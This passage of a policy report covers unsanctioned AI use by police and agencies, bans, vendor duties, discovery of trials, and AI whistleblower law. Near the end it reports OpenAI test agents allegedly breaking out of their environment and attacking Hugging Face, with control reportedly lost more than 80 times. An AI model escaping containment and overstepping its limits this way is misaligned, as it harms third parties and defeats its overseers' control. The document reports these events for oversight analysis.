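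Microsoft tried a narrower ban in June 2026, restricting employees' use of Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, because Anthropic would store prompts for 30 days and flagged prompts for up to two years. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that the block applied to internal use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Employees could still use other Claude models that stored no data. Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Microsoft also pointed them to its own alternatives while its lawyers reviewed the terms.

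This ban should be easier to follow than a general one, because Microsoft gave a specific reason, offered substitutes and controlled the product in which the block applied. But the ban had little time to show results, because GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 for every customer on 12 June, three days after adding it to Copilot and after an announcement by Anthropic.

The dispute arose because Anthropic stored the prompts to run its safety checks. Those records help a developer detect misuse, but they were also why a customer kept its staff away.

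The wording of a ban matters as much as its strictness. Handlogten found that two American state police agencies restrict AI differently. The Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI applications from its devices, while Illinois State Police bar staff from entering criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system.

| Rule | Case file pasted into a chatbot on a personal phone | New AI feature in approved software |
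|---|---|---|
| Washington State Patrol: no unauthorised AI on its devices | Not covered | Unclear |
| Illinois State Police: no protected data in public AI systems | Covered | Probably not covered |
| San Diego police: no public AI tools | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| New Zealand Police: no trial of a new tool or function without approval | Covered | Covered if it adds a significant policing capability |

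A rule about data is the easiest for an officer to apply, because the officer doesn't have to judge what counts as a device, a trial or a new function. But it doesn't cover a bad tool that stays inside the agency's own systems, so a department could sensibly have both kinds of rule.

Most local American police departments would have to write these rules themselves. The two agencies' rules apply only to their own staff. Handlogten also found state guidance on generative AI in New Jersey, New York and Washington, but state IT offices wrote it for state agencies in general, not for the police.

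### Managing without an AI policy

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment concluded that it did not need a separate AI policy. An internal AI council had told it to write one, a working group from six units had prepared a draft, and staff and their union had made almost 90 submissions. Pennington reported that the ministry dropped the work in March 2026 so that it could "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology.

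Staff already have many policies to read, and a good general IT process could cover AI without adding another. But general IT oversight usually checks whether a system is secure and works properly. It may do little to help an employee decide whether Copilot, already on their computer, is suitable for a letter about somebody's immigration case.

The ministry's own trial of AI-drafted ministerial replies shows why such questions need an answer. Seven people took part, and the assessment found that the drafts sometimes contained made-up information. Most staff accepted the first draft or changed it only slightly. The ministry found the problem because it had approved and evaluated the trial, but someone trying the same thing alone could have sent the letters without noticing the errors.

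### Approved tools, test environments and amnesties

An approved tool removes the best excuse for using an unapproved one, but the approval must cover the task staff need to do, as the English transcripts in New Zealand showed. The employer must also provide the tool soon enough. San Diego's officers spent most of a year under a ban while their department had not yet chosen a product for writing reports.

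A test environment is a closed system where staff can try a tool on invented or volunteered data. It would have suited much of the New Zealand Clearview test, because 133 of the searches used volunteers' faces and other available images. Those searches could have given police a fair idea of the software's accuracy before anyone uploaded a suspect's photo. But testing a translation tool on actors' voices would not get a detective through 250 hours of intercepted calls, so the organisation also needs a quick way to move a tool from a successful test to real work.

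An amnesty lets staff report the tools they already use without being punished. New Zealand's stocktake worked a little like one. It found that the darknet program lacked approval but didn't name the program's author, and it recommended better governance instead of discipline. Victoria's child protection department learned much less from its email to staff who had visited ChatGPT, which asked only for good examples of AI use.

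An amnesty would probably work best with a deadline, a clear promise about what the employer will not punish, and a quick decision on each tool. If the employer bans every tool that staff report, staff will report fewer next time. The promise should not cover anyone who fabricated evidence or searched for an ex-partner's face, and the employer may still need to tell people if their data went to an outside company.

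### Duties for vendors

The vendor offering a trial is often better placed to stop it than the employer, because the vendor creates every account. A simple rule would require vendors to offer trials only through a contact the customer has authorised. For example, if a police officer signed up with a police email address, the vendor would send the request to the force's contact and keep the account closed until the contact replied.

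A company offering a trial has to get confirmation of a supervisor's agreement from the authorised person, at an address that the organisation has supplied separately. Clearview took the applicant's word for it.

US agencies have used authorised contacts for free online services for years. According to *What Is a “Terms of Service” and How Do I Get One?* (2014), each agency has people who handle terms of service, and the agency contact, rather than the employee, approaches the company. The employee has the duty to ask, so a company can bypass the arrangement by emailing employees directly. A duty on the company would cover that approach too.

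Companies will sometimes change their terms for a large customer. According to Werfel's guidance, American agencies had negotiated special terms with more than 50 providers of free social media tools by 2013. The companies waived their usual indemnities and agreed to give advance notice of changes to their services. Police forces could jointly ask AI suppliers to give the same notice and to keep new AI features off until an administrator turns them on. They have the most influence over suppliers that want to sell to them.

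A specialist supplier could easily ask who had approved a trial, since a company that sells face recognition to police already knows who its customers are. A general chatbot has far more users, and its provider cannot tell that an account belongs to a detective who signs up with a private email address. Asking is harder still with models that anyone can download. Whisper needs no account, so no supplier could have asked New Zealand's investigators who had approved its use.

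## Who brings unsanctioned trials to light, and who protects them?

Journalists and leaked records exposed most of the best-known unsanctioned trials. In this table, the delay is the time from the first known use until someone outside the team challenged the trial or made it public.

| Case | First known source of discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview, Australia | Journalist | About 11 weeks |
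| Clearview, New Zealand | Journalist | About three months |
| Clearview, Canada | Leak | Four to five months |
| Clearview, Finland | Journalists, using a leak | More than a year |
| Clearview, United States | Leak | Up to about three years |
| Whisper, New Zealand | Internal check | Up to six months |
| ChatGPT, Victoria | Colleague (a department lawyer) | Three months or more |
| Copilot, Derbyshire (alleged) | Internal check | Up to 13 months |
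| GPT-4, India | Colleague | Unclear |
| Grok's instructions | Users | Hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Journalists | About two weeks |

Journalists or leaks first revealed the trials in six of the eleven cases. No regulator was the first to reveal one, although regulators later uncovered much of the detail about the police trials. Canada's privacy regulator asked about Clearview before the leak, but the RCMP gave it a wrong answer. A regulator that relies on an organisation's own answers is unlikely to learn about a trial that the organisation has missed.

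The leaks were also a matter of luck. If Clearview had guarded its customer list and search records better, most of the officers' chiefs might never have found out.

Publicly known cases make the press's role in discovering unsanctioned trials look larger than it is, because journalists publish what they find, while a supervisor who finds a trial usually deals with it in private. Suppose colleagues and managers discover 90 trials in a year and five of those become public, while journalists discover ten and publish them all. The press would account for two-thirds of the public cases but only a tenth of the discoveries.

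### What a count of zero can mean

In mid-2026 at least two English police forces were asked under freedom of information law how many officers and staff had faced disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI at work between January 2023 and the end of May 2026. Dorset Police (2026) searched their records and gave "a nil return". Greater Manchester Police (2026), a much larger force, also reported zero.

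Perhaps nobody in either force misused AI. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, or a supervisor may have spoken to an officer informally and taken no further action. Derbyshire could have given the same answer about its detective, because it referred the alleged misuse of Copilot to the watchdog only in late June, after the period in question.

Forces may also record AI misuse under another name. Cleveland Police (2026) list a 2024 case, in which an officer received a final written warning, as "Misuse of force IT systems". That could mean using a chatbot, searching a database improperly or something else. West Midlands Police sort allegations under even broader headings, such as "Honesty and Integrity".

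If a single force reports no disciplinary proceedings, that proves little. Suppose a force has 20 cases of misuse, each with an independent 5% chance of leading to proceedings. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Information requests can reveal more when they ask for documents instead of totals, as the release of the Australian Federal Police's emails about Clearview showed. But an organisation can release only what it finds when it searches, and the same force initially found nothing.

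Lists of tools have a similar weakness. Avon and Somerset Police answered one request with a list that included Copilot Chat and a redaction tool they had stopped using in March 2026. They counted only standalone AI products, so the list could leave out a new AI function in old software, and would probably leave out an unsanctioned trial. Requests for emails that mention a particular product, or for the number of visits to its website, are more likely to find one.

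### Where an employee can take a concern

An officer who sees a colleague paste witness statements into an unapproved chatbot would normally report it to a manager first. The manager can stop the use quickly but may be happy with it, as many employees in the Cybernews poll said their own managers were. The officer can bypass the manager by going to an internal hotline or a professional standards department, but the employer still controls the investigation.

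Inspectors and regulators can examine the organisation from outside. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, published an interim report in January 2026 that traced false intelligence at West Midlands Police to Copilot, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*. But outside investigators usually need a lead, and they can take months.

Legislators can ask questions in public and change the law, but companies don't always answer. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates for whistleblowers accuse OpenAI of refusing to tell members of Congress about safety incidents they had asked about.

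Journalists can't order anyone to stop a trial, and the law generally protects people who go to them less than people who go to the authorities. But publicity can work when other routes fail. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

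### California's SB 53

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation. California already protected employees who reported a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager. SB 53 added new legal duties for AI developers, and therefore new breaches to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that one such breach is a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

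SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. These "covered employees" are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow. LawAI finds it ambiguous but thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. An engineer on a product team can't be sure whether they are covered before reporting something.

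The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage as the rest of SB 53. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

The law covers only certain kinds of catastrophe, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not those that a person directs. That is a serious gap for restricted models, because a developer may restrict a model to keep people from using it for cyberattacks.

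According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused in the report.

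An employee who claims retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps employees a great deal, because managers rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining.

Other parts of SB 53 are weaker. Employees can use the anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though LawAI notes that a lawsuit by the employee could cost it more. The protections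 also leave out most contractors, so they probably wouldn't have covered a supplier's employee who knew about the unauthorised use of Mythos.

### Europe and the US Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of many EU laws. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. People can report to an authority without telling their employer first, and in limited circumstances they can go to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time.

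The European AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that Americans might take their concerns to Europe if no body at home has the same expertise. California's attorney general has announced plans to hire an AI expert, which may make that less likely. An anonymous report to Brussels might prompt an investigation, but European law would probably not help an employee whom a Californian company then dismissed.

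The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create the first federal protection specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says employees could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

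The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that binding AI safeguards more generally stalled in Congress in September.

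### Existing protection for public employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects American federal employees who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It does not cover city or county police, who rely mostly on state law. Sayidali and colleagues describe state protection as patchy and mostly limited to reports of breaches of the law.

British whistleblowing law covers police officers as well as ordinary employees. It protects a report in the public interest if the person making it reasonably believes it tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a miscarriage of justice or a danger to someone's health or safety. New Zealand's law covers reports of serious wrongdoing, including serious risks to criminal investigations or to a fair trial. A report about a transcription tool that adds words a suspect never said could plausibly qualify under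 either law.

### Two reports, tested against each law

A police officer might report a colleague for using an unapproved chatbot, and a laboratory employee might report that a team ran a restricted model without safety review. In these examples, both report to a recipient that the law recognises.

| Law | Does it protect the officer? | Does it protect the laboratory employee? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because a police force is not an AI developer | Yes, if the run broke the company's published framework or another legal duty; otherwise only a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk |
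| EU Whistleblower Directive | Perhaps, if the use broke data protection law; national rules vary | Only if the run broke EU law, which a small internal experiment probably does not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Unclear, since the bill is aimed mainly at AI companies | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, for a federal officer who reasonably believes that the use broke the law; no, for local police | No, because the employer is private |
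| British whistleblowing law | Yes, if the officer reasonably suspects a breach of data protection law or a risk to a fair trial | Only if the employee reasonably suspects a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health or safety |

Most of these answers change if the cases are slightly milder. Suppose the officer's colleague pasted in only an invented training scenario, which broke the force's rules but exposed nobody's information. Suppose also that an engineer in the laboratory tried a model for an afternoon without a team leader's permission, and the company's published framework did not require that permission. Nobody came to harm, and no catastrophe was likely. Neither case reaches any of the harm thresholds or clearly breaks the law, so a colleague who reported it would have little or no legal protection.

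There are good reasons not to extend whistleblower law to every broken office rule, since courts would then have to deal with trivial disputes. But many unsanctioned trials have broken only an office rule at the early stage when they are easiest to stop, so protection for the people who report them then has to come mainly from the employer's own policy.

A pending lawsuit could narrow the gap for laboratories. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during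 testing.

The attorney general brought the case under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. If the court agrees that such testing is unlawful, any California employee who reports similar conduct to the government could be protected, even if the risk isn't catastrophic. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI gave investigators little more than public information and redacted messages. Insiders who know what happened are especially valuable when a company tells investigators so little.

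### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI has published a Raising Concerns Policy, and its Preparedness Framework directs employees to use it if they suspect a breach of the framework. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic's channel would help with the engineer's afternoon experiment only if the experiment had broken the policy itself.

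Google DeepMind has been in a dispute with its staff over the same kind of agreement. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that many employees in London had to sign one to get their jobs. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new staff, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

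British law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the clause cannot lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime to a regulator. It could still discourage public criticism that the law doesn't protect, and it may also frighten people who don't know what the law covers. One DeepMind employee told the Post that the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if the company could not enforce it.

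In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter about broad confidentiality agreements. Grassley's bill responds partly to such complaints. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have backed the bill.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

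Their accounts differ. Wang described accidentally opening an executive's email because of an IT error and reporting it within minutes. Balesni said the company had objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. Korbak had been a contact for independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The public does not know exactly what information was involved, so it is too early to call the dismissals retaliation.

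Even if the researchers acted for good reasons, they may have had no legal protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said that Californian law protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, tentatively reaches the same conclusion. An employee may naturally take a technical worry to an outside safety group, whose staff can understand it, but the law instead protects reports to officials who may not understand it.

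The dismissals could discourage others, whatever the real reason for them, because a colleague who cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or a safety warning may avoid both. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect.

An earlier case shows how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the reason was sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof would help someone in that position only if the complaint qualified for protection, and a risk to children from a consumer product would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

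### Objections to encouraging reports

Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the OpenAI investigation concerned the design of the company's infrastructure, which could help an attacker. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private groups. But an employee can report a skipped review without revealing how a model works, because the name of the model, the date and the missing approval are usually enough for an investigator to begin.

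Reporting to the authorities also does less damage to trade secrets than leaking. This is a reason to make official reporting effective, which requires people who can assess reports and act on them. LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a report describes a danger but no breach of the law.

False reports are a more serious problem for everyday chatbot use. Even Victoria's reviewers could not always tell ChatGPT's writing from poor casework, and a colleague who dislikes someone's writing could easily accuse them by mistake or out of malice. The "reasonable cause" test gives some protection against guesses. An employer can also check logs before it confronts anyone, and it should not discipline someone on an unsupported suspicion.

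Encouraging people to report each other can also damage a team. Officers who depend on one another in dangerous situations may see a report about a chatbot as a betrayal, and staff who fear their colleagues may hide their screens. Employers can reduce this damage by asking for reports about tools instead of people. For example, an employee could write, "Our unit needs an approved translator, because some of us use a public website," which gives the security office enough to act on without naming anyone.

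That approach would not suit someone who fabricates evidence, because the employer needs to identify that person. Anonymous channels are better for such cases, but they work less well in small teams. If only two people saw a detective paste a statement into a chatbot, the detective will have a good idea of who reported it.
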